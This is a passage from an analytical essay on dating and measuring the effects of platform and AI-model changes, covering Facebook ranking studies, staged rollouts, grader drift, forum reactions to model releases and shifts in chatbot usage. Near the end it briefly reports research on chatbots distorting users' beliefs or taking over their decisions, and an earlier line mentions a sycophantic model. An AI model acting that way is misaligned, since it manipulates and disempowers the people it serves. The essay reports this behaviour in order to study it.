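| 1 April 2024 | 4 March to 19 May | Presidential election, 5 November 2024 |
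| 9 December 2024 | 11 November to 12 January | End of the policy of showing less news, 7 January 2025 |

Only two of the 13 events, the Canadian ban and the end of the policy in January 2025, fall inside the interval for their break. Eight of the 13 happened after the estimated date of the break they are meant to explain.

The 2018 announcement came 67 days before the estimated break and 25 days before the interval begins. That delay is plausible, since Facebook had said the updates would take a few months. But other events within the interval could also have caused the break. On 17 March, two days before the estimated date, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Average reactions per post were about 21% lower in the period after this break than in the one before. Talaga and colleagues do not list this difference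 among their statistically significant changes.

The three breaks matched to presidential elections came 20 to 31 weeks before the vote. These matches could be right, since a campaign can raise interest in news long before election day. But American presidential campaigns last so long that a break at almost any point in an election year would fit.

The April 2020 break shows how much the choice of cause depends on the researcher. Fraxanet and colleagues also found a break that spring and linked it to a ranking change, while Talaga and colleagues linked theirs to the November election. The pandemic could also explain both breaks. Even the direction of the change is unclear. Fraxanet and colleagues saw engagement begin to fall, but Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions per post were 55% higher in the eleven months after the break than in the two years before it. Both results could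 be right, because the first study measured total engagement with web links and the second measured reactions to each post by selected outlets.

### How easily a break finds a match

Talaga and colleagues list 399 company announcements over 3,332 days, or one every 8.4 days on average. If announcements fall at random at a rate of r per day, the chance that a window of w days contains at least one is

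1 − e^(−rw)

The intervals around the 11 breaks are nine to eleven weeks long. A ten-week window would contain about eight announcements on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9%. A break caused by something else would therefore almost certainly have an announcement near it too.

Not all 399 announcements concern ranking, so this overstates the number of plausible matches. If only one in ten did, there would still be a 57% chance that a ten-week window contained at least one. Accepting events outside the interval, as the study mostly does, and including elections and inaugurations as possible causes raise the chance further. The one break without a match, in October 2022, could easily have had one, since Elon Musk bought Twitter four days before the estimated date and the United States held midterm elections eight days after it.

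Talaga and colleagues also point out that seven of the 11 breaks came after February 2021, when Facebook began testing ways to show less news. This is weak evidence, because that period makes up 44% of the study. If 11 breaks were placed at random, seven or more would fall in it about 16% of the time.

The weekly reactions were also highly autocorrelated, with an estimated ρ of 0.985. At that value, half of a random shock remains after 46 weeks, so the series can drift up or down for months without any event, and a changepoint program may report this drift as breaks. But the high ρ could also result from real breaks, because a lasting shift in level looks like a shock that never fades. Hansen counts tests that distinguish these two situations among the major advances in the field.

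After finding the breaks, Talaga and colleagues tested whether average reactions differed between neighbouring periods. Reactions fell from 1,793 to 1,185 per post across the April 2022 break (p = 0.020) and from 845 to 520 across the June 2023 break (p = 0.003). They corrected for multiple comparisons but treated the break dates as fixed, even though they had estimated them from the same posts. In the simple case that Andrews tabulated, a p-value of 0.003 calculated for a single date rises to about 0.05 after accounting for the search over dates. Talaga and colleagues used a more complicated model, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

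These problems cast more doubt on the dates and causes of individual breaks than on the overall decline. Reactions fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, far too much for a search over dates to explain, and reactions to non-news pages did not fall with them. Talaga and colleagues accept that they cannot tie their estimates to individual changes, and interpret each estimate as the combined effect of the changes made around that time.

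### Starting from a list of updates

McNally and Bastos (2025), in *The News Feed is not a Black Box*, instead started with a timeline of 52 News Feed ranking updates between 2011 and 2020, which they compiled from company announcements, engineering papers, leaks and other sources. They graded each update by its likely impact and by whether it favoured trusted news sources, then compared the timeline with Facebook engagement for articles in five sections of the Guardian. The newspaper had published about a million articles over the period, and they could match 576,673 of them to engagement data.

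Their first method, cross-correlation, shifts one series in time against the other to find the delay at which the two agree best. That delay was between 19 and 24 days in all five sections. They then used a Granger test to check whether one series can be predicted better from the past values of both series than from its own past values alone. Although it is often called "Granger causality", it is a test of prediction. The result was significant only for the News section, at a lag of 19 days (F = 1.68, p = 0.033). McNally and Bastos conclude that ranking updates affected hard news about three weeks later and had less effect on opinion, lifestyle, sport and arts.

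This design analyses all 52 dates together, which avoids matching each break to a convenient event. The result is still fragile. With five independent tests and no real effects, the smallest p-value would be 0.033 or lower about 15% of the time. A simple correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. McNally and Bastos also tried lags from 1 to 30 days, which made a chance finding more likely, although results at neighbouring lags are too similar to count as separate tests. An earlier version, McNally and Bastos (2022), in *Auditing Facebook Algorithms*, reports almost the same p-value for News but a best delay of 21 days.

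A significant result for News and insignificant results for the other sections do not show that the sections differ, either. The p-value for News could have fallen just below the threshold and the p-value for Sport just above it. To support their conclusion, McNally and Bastos would have to test the difference between sections directly.

The timeline may also depend partly on the outcome. Changes that greatly reduce publishers' traffic are more likely to attract press coverage and leaks, so a timeline compiled from such sources could omit an update that no publisher noticed.

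McNally and Bastos also searched for unusual days in the engagement series. Two-thirds of the unusual days in the News section fell in 2016, mostly in June, and they attribute these to Facebook's decision to rank posts from friends and family higher. But Facebook announced that change only on 29 June. Britain had voted to leave the European Union on 23 June, and the referendum is at least as good an explanation for unusual engagement with a British newspaper.

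Both dates also fall inside the interval for the first break that Talaga and colleagues found. The friends-and-family change fits the date of that break better than a November election does, but the direction of the shift in reactions favours the election campaign. Reactions to the American outlets were 59% higher after the break, and a ranking that put friends ahead of publishers should have lowered them. A researcher can use direction as evidence only after deciding what effect each candidate cause should have.

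### Phased rollouts

McNally and Bastos suggest that the three-week delay they found may reflect companies releasing software in stages. Staged release is a problem for both known and estimated dates because it makes the change appear gradually instead of all at once.

Suppose 12% of a chatbot's answers cite a news source, and an update raises the rate by 3 percentage points for everyone who receives it. The provider gives the update to another tenth of users each week, so the overall rate climbs by 0.3 points a week for ten weeks, to 15%. With 20 steady weeks on either side and no random noise, the single step that best fits the series falls in the sixth week of the rollout, even though the rate rose by the same amount in every week of the rollout. The estimated increase is also only 2.7 points, because the periods before and after the step both include part of the rollout.

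Using the true start date does not solve the problem. A segmented regression with T set to the first week of the rollout estimates a jump of 1.5 points, followed by a rise of 0.07 points a week. By the final week, the estimated effect is 3.6 points and still growing, although the real effect stopped growing 20 weeks earlier.

If the provider discloses how the rollout progressed, the analyst can replace the on-off switch D_t with s_t, the share of users who have the new version:

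Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·s_t + e_t

In the example, this gives the correct 3 points, as does leaving out the ten rollout weeks and comparing the steady periods before and after. Noise would make every estimate less exact. Gradual changes are also harder to detect, and Estima warns that a test designed for a sharp break may do worse when coefficients change gradually.

Facebook phased in its reduction of news over an especially long period. The company began tests in February 2021, widened them in August, extended the change to more users in May 2022 and applied it to everyone that July. Three of the breaks that Talaga and colleagues found fall within those 17 months. They may reflect one uneven rollout rather than three separate events.

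### Which date counts

Change.org's AI writing tool has two valid start dates, each suited to a different question. Corpus and colleagues date the full launch in the United States, Britain and Canada to 2 October 2023, but the company had begun testing the tool on some users 26 weeks earlier, at the start of April.

A comparison of petitions just before and just after 2 October would measure only what the full launch added, because some people already had the tool. If half of users had it by September and the effect grew in proportion to access, about half of the 54-word increase would already have happened, and the comparison would find only the other 27 words. Corpus and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of access to the tool, so they compared the 65 weeks before any testing with the 11 weeks after the full launch. They also registered their main analysis in advance, which made it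 harder to choose the dates that gave the most striking result.

A researcher who leaves out the test period has to project the old trend across an extra 26 weeks, and any error in its slope makes the projection less accurate the further it extends. With 65 weekly observations and independent errors, the standard error of the projected trend is about 60% larger at the full launch than at the start of testing. Corpus and colleagues reduced this problem by using Australian petitions to see how petitions developed during those months without the tool. A researcher with only one series would have to rely on the projection.

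An automatic search might have returned neither date, because the strongest apparent break could have been one of the short-lived spikes from the company's prompt experiments.

The same choice comes up when a provider releases an AI model in stages. It might test a new version on a small share of conversations, then release it to subscribers and later to everyone else, with programmers getting access on a different day. The announcement gives one date, which may fall anywhere in this process. When the data are averages over all users, it is often best to use a range of dates and leave out the weeks inside it.

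A staged release can be an advantage if the records show which version produced each answer. During the rollout, some users have the old version while others have the new one, and the same outside events affect both groups. If the provider chose the users at random, comparing the groups is an ordinary experiment. If subscribers got the new version first, the groups probably differed beforehand, so the analyst should compare how much each group's answers changed.

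Without version records, a researcher may have to estimate the date of a change from the answers, and the estimate must be precise to be useful. The documented releases behind DeepSeek's deepseek-chat identifier came about once every 58 days. If releases came at random at that rate, a ten-week interval would contain at least one about 70% of the time, so finding one there would mean little. A three-day interval would contain one only 5% of the time. A busy chatbot produces enough answers for daily or even hourly measurement, so a researcher could date a sharp change to a three-day interval, but no number of answers would make that possible for a slow rollout.

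## What counts as what users receive

The second of the five conditions is a series that records what users receive, in the same way throughout. If the series measures something else, an exact date is of little use. Researchers outside the companies seldom have a series that meets this condition. They usually measure something related, such as what publishers post or what users complain about, and assume that it changes along with what people see.

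### Available, shown, reacted to, talked about

A news link on Facebook can enter a dataset at four stages. It is available to a user once a friend or a followed page has posted it. It is shown if it appears in the user's feed, and only then does it count as exposure. The user may react to it with a click, a like or a comment. And people may talk about the feed as a whole, for instance by complaining that it has filled up with politics. Each stage has a counterpart in a deployed AI system:

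| Quantity | Facebook | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Posts the ranking could choose from | Answers the model could produce |
| Shown | Posts that appeared in the feed | Answers that real users got |
| Reacted to | Clicks, likes, comments, shares | Ratings and follow-up requests |
| Talked about | Complaints and survey answers about the feed | Forum posts and app reviews |

Unlike a feed, which draws on an inventory of posts, a model generates each answer with some probability that depends on the request. Researchers learn about those probabilities by sending the model prompts, but the responses show what it can produce, not what users received.

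The four quantities can change independently. Suppose the pages a user follows publish 1,000 posts a week, 180 of them political, and the feed shows 100 of the posts, 18 of them political. The user comments on four of the political ones. A new ranking then raises the number of political posts in the feed to 30, but the user still comments on four. Exposure to politics has risen by two-thirds, although political posts are still 18% of what is available.

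In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) measured the gap between shares and views for 130,448 widely circulated URLs from 2017 to 2022. Links that people shared more also got more views, but the relationship was weaker for links with intensely partisan audiences. Among links with the same number of shares, those from more credible sources got substantially more views. Measuring news diets by shares would therefore make the news people saw look more partisan and less reliable than it was. Clicks, which Fraxanet and colleagues used for their quality measure, are closer to exposure because people can only click on links they have seen.

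### Supply data and the 2018 change

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, tried to measure exposure without data from users' feeds. They recruited 1,115 American users, who donated lists of the public pages and groups they followed. The lists covered 251,220 pages and groups. The researchers sampled a tenth of these and collected 193 million of their posts, dated January 2012 to July 2023, through CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public content. A language model labelled each English or Spanish post as political or not, with 97% accuracy on 500 posts the researchers had labelled themselves. About 18% of what an average user could have seen from these sources was political.

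To estimate the effect of the 2018 change, they used a Bayesian structural time-series model, a more flexible relative of segmented regression:

y_t = μ_t + γ_t + x_t·β_t + ε_t

- y_t is the outcome, here either the share or the number of political posts.
- μ_t is the underlying level, which has a slope. Both can drift over time, whereas segmented regression fits a fixed straight line.
- γ_t captures weekly and yearly cycles.
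- x_t stands for other series that help to predict the outcome, and β_t for the weight each one gets.
- ε_t is noise.

The analyst fits the model only to the period before the event. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each component, and the analyst draws from that range many times to simulate how the series might have continued without the event. The average gap between the observed series and the simulated paths is the estimated effect, and the spread of the gaps gives its uncertainty. Zaman and colleagues added up the gaps over windows of one to four years and divided the sum by the predicted total.

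In the first year after the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted, and over four years it was 22.1% higher. These are relative increases, so the first would raise a share of 18% to 20.8%. The number of political posts stayed within 1% of the prediction throughout. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered out many non-political posts that drew little engagement, while political posts remained because they start conversations.

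But their data cannot show what the ranking filtered out. A post that Facebook puts at the bottom of every feed still appears in CrowdTangle. If the number of political posts held steady while their share rose by 15.5%, the total number of posts must have fallen by about 13%. With political posts starting at 18% of the total, the pages and groups would have published about 16% fewer non-political posts. A ranking can cause that only indirectly, for example if pages that lose their audience post less or close down, as LittleThings did.

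That would still be an important effect, since it changes which posts are available to rank. But the political share of what people saw could have risen by much more than 15.5%, or fallen, depending on which of the remaining posts Facebook showed them and how many friends' posts it mixed in. Zaman and colleagues call this difference between potential and actual exposure their most significant limitation. In their defence, they cite Meta's reports that followed pages and groups supplied 30% to 40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022. Their data do not cover the sources of the other 60% to 70%.

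In 2021, Facebook began to reduce political content in the feed. Zaman and colleagues found that the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent and that their share did not change significantly. They infer that users probably noticed little difference. Yet Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to posts by news organisations fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. The two results are consistent if publishers kept posting and Facebook stopped showing people the posts.

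The estimates have statistical weaknesses too. The predictors in x_t must be unaffected by the change, but Zaman and colleagues include overall activity levels among them, and they report that total posts fell after the 2018 change. If the model gave that predictor much weight, its prediction for political posts would have fallen as well, and a real decline in political posts could look like no change. The four-year window also includes the pandemic and the 2021 change. Each user donated a list of pages only once, so the data omit pages they had already stopped following.

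Supply data are more useful alongside a record of what people saw, because researchers need both to separate the effect of supply from the effect of ranking. Suppose political posts rose from 18% to 21% of the supply and from 18% to 30% of views. If the ranking had not changed, the political share of views would have reached only about 21%, so the other nine points would come from the ranking.

### When the measuring instrument changes

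Facebook's URL dataset does count views, but The New York Times reported in September 2021 that its American figures covered only about half of Facebook's users in the country (*Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*). The dataset left out everyone who had not engaged with enough political pages for the company to estimate a political leaning. According to Fraxanet and colleagues, the excluded users account for more than half of engagement on the platform. Researchers had by then worked with the data for about two years. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to their finished paper, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, saying that it described only half of American users.

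A smaller share of the missing users' clicks went to fake news. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis for December 2018 with Facebook's corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The correction lowered the share of all clicks that went to fake news from 10% to 7%. If the missing users had made half of all clicks, about 4% of their clicks would have gone to fake news.

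An error that starts or stops partway through a series creates a false break, while a constant error only shifts the level. A researcher who used the faulty files for the early months and the corrected ones for later months would have seen fake news drop by three percentage points on a day when the feed had not changed. Facebook reportedly corrected the past data as well, which avoids that particular break.

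Data that leave out the same people throughout can still hide a real break if those people respond differently from the rest. Fraxanet and colleagues observed that low-rated outlets disappeared in early 2018 mainly among users in the political centre and those without an assigned leaning. If the data had left out users without an assigned leaning, the drop in clicks on low-rated outlets would probably have looked smaller.

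The dataset's threshold of about 100 public shares causes a subtler problem, because a ranking change can alter how many URLs reach it. For example, the dataset leaves out a link with 90 public shares and 5,000 views. If a new ranking encourages sharing and a similar link later gets 108 shares and 5,000 views, recorded views rise by 5,000, even though people saw the second link no more than the first.

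*Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a study of the same dataset, presents evidence that this happened on a large scale. The study compares monthly totals of URLs, shares and comments in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021. Countries with very different politics and media had almost the same curve, with a decline through 2017, a rebound in 2018 and a peak in February and March 2020. The study proposes that changes to the ranking altered a URL's chance of crossing the threshold in every country at once. The apparent surge at the start of the pandemic was largely the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019.

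The 2018 break in news engagement has the same shape. Fraxanet and colleagues expected the threshold to have little effect on their results because they studied only popular domains. But each article on a popular site still needs 100 shares to be included, so part of the rise they found could come from more articles qualifying. If so, the ranking change did cause the break in the data, but the break overstates how much more news people saw.

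Studies of chatbots run a similar risk when software grades the answers. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error both before and after an update. The grader catches 80% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, so the measured error rate is 9.8%. The researchers then switch to a newer grader, which catches 95% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. The measured rate rises to 13.1%, and if the switch falls near the date of the update, the chatbot will seem to have become much less accurate.

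Researchers can avoid this by storing the answers and grading all of them again with one version of the grader. If that is too expensive, they can run both versions on the same few hundred answers and adjust for the difference. If the grader runs on a provider's servers, the provider may update it without notice, so downloading a model and keeping the copy is safer. Even then, the grader may make different mistakes on the old and new answers, for instance if the updated chatbot expresses its errors more confidently, so people should check a sample of answers from before and after the update.

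### Model releases on forums and in app reviews

Several studies have treated the release of a model as the interruption. They avoid most of the problems with ranking data because they use forum posts and app reviews, which are public and dated. They measure the fourth quantity, what people say.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where people discuss romantic relationships with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o, the model many of these people relied on. The researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments, scored the emotional tone of each from its words, averaged the scores by day and fitted an interrupted time series with the break set at the release date. Valence, a measure of how pleasant the language is, rose by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day afterwards.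 Dominance, which reflects how much in control the writers sound, also turned from a slight rise to a decline. The immediate change at the release was small for both measures.

The missing jump is a reason for caution, because replacing a model changes the answers as soon as a user is switched over, but the forum's mood declined gradually. At those rates, valence would have been 0.05 below its old trend after 100 days. Part of the decline could reflect what people chose to talk about. A third of the material concerned model changes or ways of coping with them, and posts about model changes were much more negative than the rest. The forum's mood would therefore fall as that topic spread, even if the answers stayed the same after the first day.

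The sampling may also have contributed. Reddit's interface returns at most 1,000 posts per query, so between October and December 2025 Lee and colleagues requested the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added more material from the users they found. In a forum with more than 75,000 members, the newest posts probably all came from after the release, while many of the older ones were in the sample because they had been popular. If popular posts are more cheerful than everyday ones, this difference alone would make the average tone decline.

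Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Many described real changes in the answers, such as more refusals and less humour, but some preferred the new model, and one found it "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". People also tried to undo the change by rewriting their instructions or moving their companion to another company's model. Their October posts may therefore describe answers they had already helped to repair.

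A much broader study covers releases by six providers. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) started from 668,063 posts in 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to find posts about a single AI system and label the writer's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. For each release, they compared posts from equal periods before and after the date, ranging from 25 days on each side for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI.

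| Release | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 points | +8.0 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points |

This before-and-after comparison does not adjust for the existing trend, but for GPT-5 the trend makes little difference. The negative share of posts about OpenAI had been growing by about 0.12 percentage points a week. The midpoints of the two 46-day windows are six and a half weeks apart, so the trend accounts for less than one point of the 10.3-point shift. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also used one grader, running on their own machines, for all the posts. In a check on 150 posts, it labelled about 51 as negative, while a majority of human readers labelled 42 that way. If it erred at the same rate throughout, the measured negative share would be wrong,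 but the shift would be affected much less.

The shifts look real, but they were largely caused by things other than the models' answers. Many of the complaints about DeepSeek R1 came from people who could not get an answer because the service was overloaded. Posts about it also rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after, so the people posting changed from a small group of early users to a much larger one. With GPT-4o, the largest change was a 19.4-point rise in posts about disappointed expectations, mostly because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that people could not yet use. Claude 4 came out alongside wider access to Claude Code, a programming tool, and much of the enthusiasm was about the tool. After GPT-5, some people complained about worse writing or code, which does concern the answers, but others were angry that they could no longer choose the old model.

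In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, to the version available when each review appeared. If the average rating moved by more than 0.3 stars from one version to the next, they called the new version a "shock". Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger. Negative reviews complained about censorship, login failures, advertising and forgetful or repetitive characters.

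The threshold of 0.3 stars was roughly the average change between versions, so shocks were not unusual. A shock also means little when versions have few reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two successive versions have 25 reviews each, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 stars about half the time by chance, but almost never if they have 1,000 reviews each.

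App versions are also a poor guide to model updates. The model behind an app like this normally runs on the company's servers, so the company can replace it without releasing a new app version, and a new version may change only the interface. Munira and Manikonda do not claim to isolate the effect of an update, and they did not follow individual users from one version to the next.

Public reactions can also miss an important change. In the earlier example of a phased rollout, suppose an update raises the share of answers citing a news source from 12% to 15%. Someone who gets 20 answers a week would see an average of three that cite a news source, up from 2.4. No user is likely to notice this, let alone post about it, although the difference is large across millions of users. Forum data are good for detecting changes that upset people, but much worse for detecting changes in accuracy, sourcing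 or political slant that no individual can see.

### Records of the answers themselves

Three kinds of record contain the answers that people got. Provider logs are the most complete, because they can hold the request, the answer, the time and the model version for every user, which is what an interrupted time series needs. But the company decides who may analyse them, and privacy usually means that outsiders get summaries instead of conversations. Those summaries need to be checked against a separate record. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* recounts that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error in the URL dataset by comparing the dataset with a separate report that Facebook had published about its top posts.

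Researchers could see what users received by asking them to donate their saved chat histories, much as Facebook users donated their lists of pages in the study by Zaman and colleagues. Researchers can recruit people after an update and still get answers from before it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 15% in a simple comparison, they would need about 2,000 independent answers on each side of the date. Forty people could supply that number with 50 answers each per side, although several answers from one conversation carry less information than independent ones. The larger problem is that volunteers may differ from other users and may delete some conversations before donating the rest.

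Some chatbots also reply in public. On X, for example, users can tag xAI's chatbot Grok in a post, and anyone can read the answer. Researchers can collect these exchanges with their dates, without help from donors, and look directly for a break in the public replies. But people who ask in public may want to win an argument, and the company can give the public version different instructions from the private one. A break in public replies is therefore only weak evidence of a change in private chats.

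### Access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers have lost some access to Facebook data. According to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*, the URL dataset stops at the end of October 2022, and the company shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. For chatbots, the main new means of access is the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. This category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the Commission has designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

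Those duties include giving researchers access to data under Article 40. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe two routes in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or media pluralism, and to assess what the company does about them. Under Article 40(12), researchers who haven't been through that vetting, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. The second route will probably provide little data on a chatbot, because most answers are visible only to the person who asked.

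The first could yield a great deal. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, already uses it to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. A researcher could similarly ask OpenAI for daily figures on which news sources ChatGPT cited, broken down by model version, and look for a break at an update. A sample of the underlying answers would also help, because one fixed grader could then assess all of them.

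It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the EU's search engine designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not appear to separate these functions, and they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users there. On Stan's reading, researchers could follow changes in answers that draw on the web, but not in the advice, explanations and conversation that ChatGPT produces without searching.

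## Changes in who uses the system and what they ask

The third condition is that users and their requests stay stable, or that the researcher adjusts for how they changed. ChatGPT's users in October may differ from its users in August, and they may ask for different things. A researcher who has a dated sample of ChatGPT's answers and grades all of them with one fixed program could therefore still misread a break in the series. Whether and how to adjust depends on what the researcher wants to know.

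### Two questions about the same break

A developer deciding whether to undo an update wants to know whether the system now answers the same request differently. A health regulator may care more about whether users as a whole now receive different answers. If twice as many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, the public gets twice as much medical advice from it, even if it answers each question as before.

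A composition change can come from new users (population drift) or from existing users asking different things (behavioural drift). It introduces error into the answer to the developer's question but is part of the answer to the regulator's. Analysts who report one average before an update and one after often don't make clear which question they are answering.

### Separating rates from mix

Suppose an analyst sorts requests into types. Let s_i be the share of requests that are of type i, and r_i the rate at which some behaviour appears in answers to that type. The overall average is

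A = Σ s_i·r_i

and its change from before the update to after it splits exactly into two parts:

ΔA = Σ s̄_i·Δr_i + Σ r̄_i·Δs_i

The bars stand for the average of the before and after values. The first sum is the part due to changed rates, and the second is the part due to the changed mix of requests.

A chatbot that handles only health and coding requests might make an unsupported factual claim in 20% of its health answers and 5% of its coding answers.

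| | Before | New mix, old rates | New mix, new rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health share of requests | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Rate in health answers | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Rate in coding answers | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Overall average | 9.5% | 12.5% | 14% |

In the middle column, the average rises by 3 points although the model has not changed. In the last column, the model has become somewhat worse at both kinds of request, and the average rises by 4.5 points. Health requests averaged 40% of the total over the two periods, so the changed rates contribute 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. The rates averaged 21% for health requests and 5.5% for other requests, so the changed mix contributes 0.2 × 21 − 0.2 × 5.5 = 3.1 points.

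The split depends slightly on the weights. Changes in the rates contribute 1.3 points when weighted by the old mix and 1.5 when weighted by the new one. The gap grows when the mix shifts a lot and the rates change by very different amounts.

The overall average can move in the opposite direction from the rate for every topic. If the update had lowered the rates to 18% for health and 4% for coding, the average would still have risen from 9.5% to 11%. An analyst looking only at the average would report that the update had made the chatbot worse, even though it had improved both kinds of answer.

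### Facebook's users around the 2018 change

Researchers cannot do this calculation for Facebook with people in place of request types, because the URL dataset does not include the number of people who produced its counts. The rise in news clicks that Fraxanet and colleagues found after 2017 could have happened because more people used Facebook, because the same people used it more, or because they clicked on more of the links they saw.

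Dividing engagement by views roughly controls for the first two possibilities. When Fraxanet and colleagues did this, active engagement such as comments and shares rose steadily relative to views over the four years, whereas the raw totals fell and then recovered. This suggests that much of the turn in early 2018 was common to views and active engagement. A change in overall use of Facebook would affect both, as would a change in how many links reached the dataset's sharing threshold.

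Ratios such as comments per view can also change when the mix of users changes. Users without an assigned political leaning had about three times as many views as those with one, but a similar amount of active engagement. If some of these mostly passive users had left, comments per view would have risen without anyone commenting more.

User numbers fell slightly just before the break. Facebook had 184 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2017, down from 185 million the quarter before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook user growth slows, and people are spending less time* (2018). It was the first such fall in the company's history. MarTech's *Facebook’s Q4 ad revenue swells despite decreases in time spent* puts the loss at 700,000 people, or about 0.4%.

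A loss of 700,000 daily users can't explain much of the drop in low-rated clicks in March 2018. For departures alone to cut the low-rated share from 28% to 20%, the users who left would have to have made 10% of all clicks, every one of them on a low-rated site. Each would have to have clicked more than 25 times as often as the average user. The number who left was probably larger than 700,000, since that figure subtracts new arrivals from departures. Even so, changes in how long people stayed probably mattered more than changes in how many came. Time spent on the site fell by roughly 5%, more than ten times the percentage fall in daily users.

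Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, reports no noticeable change in the trend of new users at the time of the 2018 ranking change, and concludes that existing users must have changed their behaviour. This evidence is partial, because figures on new users don't measure how many people left or visited less often. Shaw also notes that each user keeps the same political category throughout the dataset, so no one moved between political groups during the period, although the people active within each group could still have changed.

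The Cambridge Analytica news is harder to dismiss, because it broke in the same month as the drop in low-rated clicks and soon before the rebound. Total engagement rose, which is evidence against a mass departure in protest. But if the people who left or cut back were mostly readers of well-rated outlets, the low-rated share among the remaining users would have gone up, as it did after March. News quality declined within every political group, so a loss of liberal users alone would not explain the change. Within each group, the people who left or cut back would need to have read better-rated news than the rest. Data without user counts cannot rule this out.

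### How quickly AI use changes

Facebook was a mature service in 2018, and its North American audience changed slowly. ChatGPT's use has changed much faster. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, with most of the increase coming within about a year. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5%. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from people changing how they used ChatGPT after they joined, rather than from new users. The number of work messages still more than tripled, so a regulator counting faulty work answers could see more of them even as their share of all answers fell.

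ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male, but by early 2026 people with typically feminine names made up more than half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

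OpenAI thinks its coding agent, Codex, is drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. The company's figures cover only individual ChatGPT plans and exclude Codex. If the difficult programming questions move to Codex and the easy ones stay, ChatGPT's coding answers will seem to improve.

A steady change in composition is a smaller problem for an interrupted time series than these figures suggest. If the non-work share rises by 20 points in a year, it rises by about 0.4 points a week. For a behaviour that appears in 20% of non-work answers and 5% of work answers, the overall rate would rise by roughly 0.06 points a week, and a segmented regression would treat that rise as part of the existing trend. Sudden shifts are a more serious problem. For example, ChatGPT use for tutoring follows the school year, so an update released in the first week of term coincides with a jump in the number of students.

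Estimates of the mix also depend on whose conversations researchers can get. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified 61.1% of 37,845 Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global data. The Australian conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset collected through a third-party chatbot whose users know that their chats will be shared. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title as the 2025 paper, found a work share of 18.5% in India, where its sample was young and included many students. A researcher who used one of these sources before an update and another after it would find a large change in use that had nothing to do with the update.

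Even OpenAI's figures are hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues put work's share of global use at 27% in 2025, ten points below the figure in the Australian comparison. Work use may have grown, or the sample or classification may have changed.

### Disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

The best published attempt to separate rates from mix in a chatbot's records comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion of being under surveillance, or write every message a user sends to a romantic partner.

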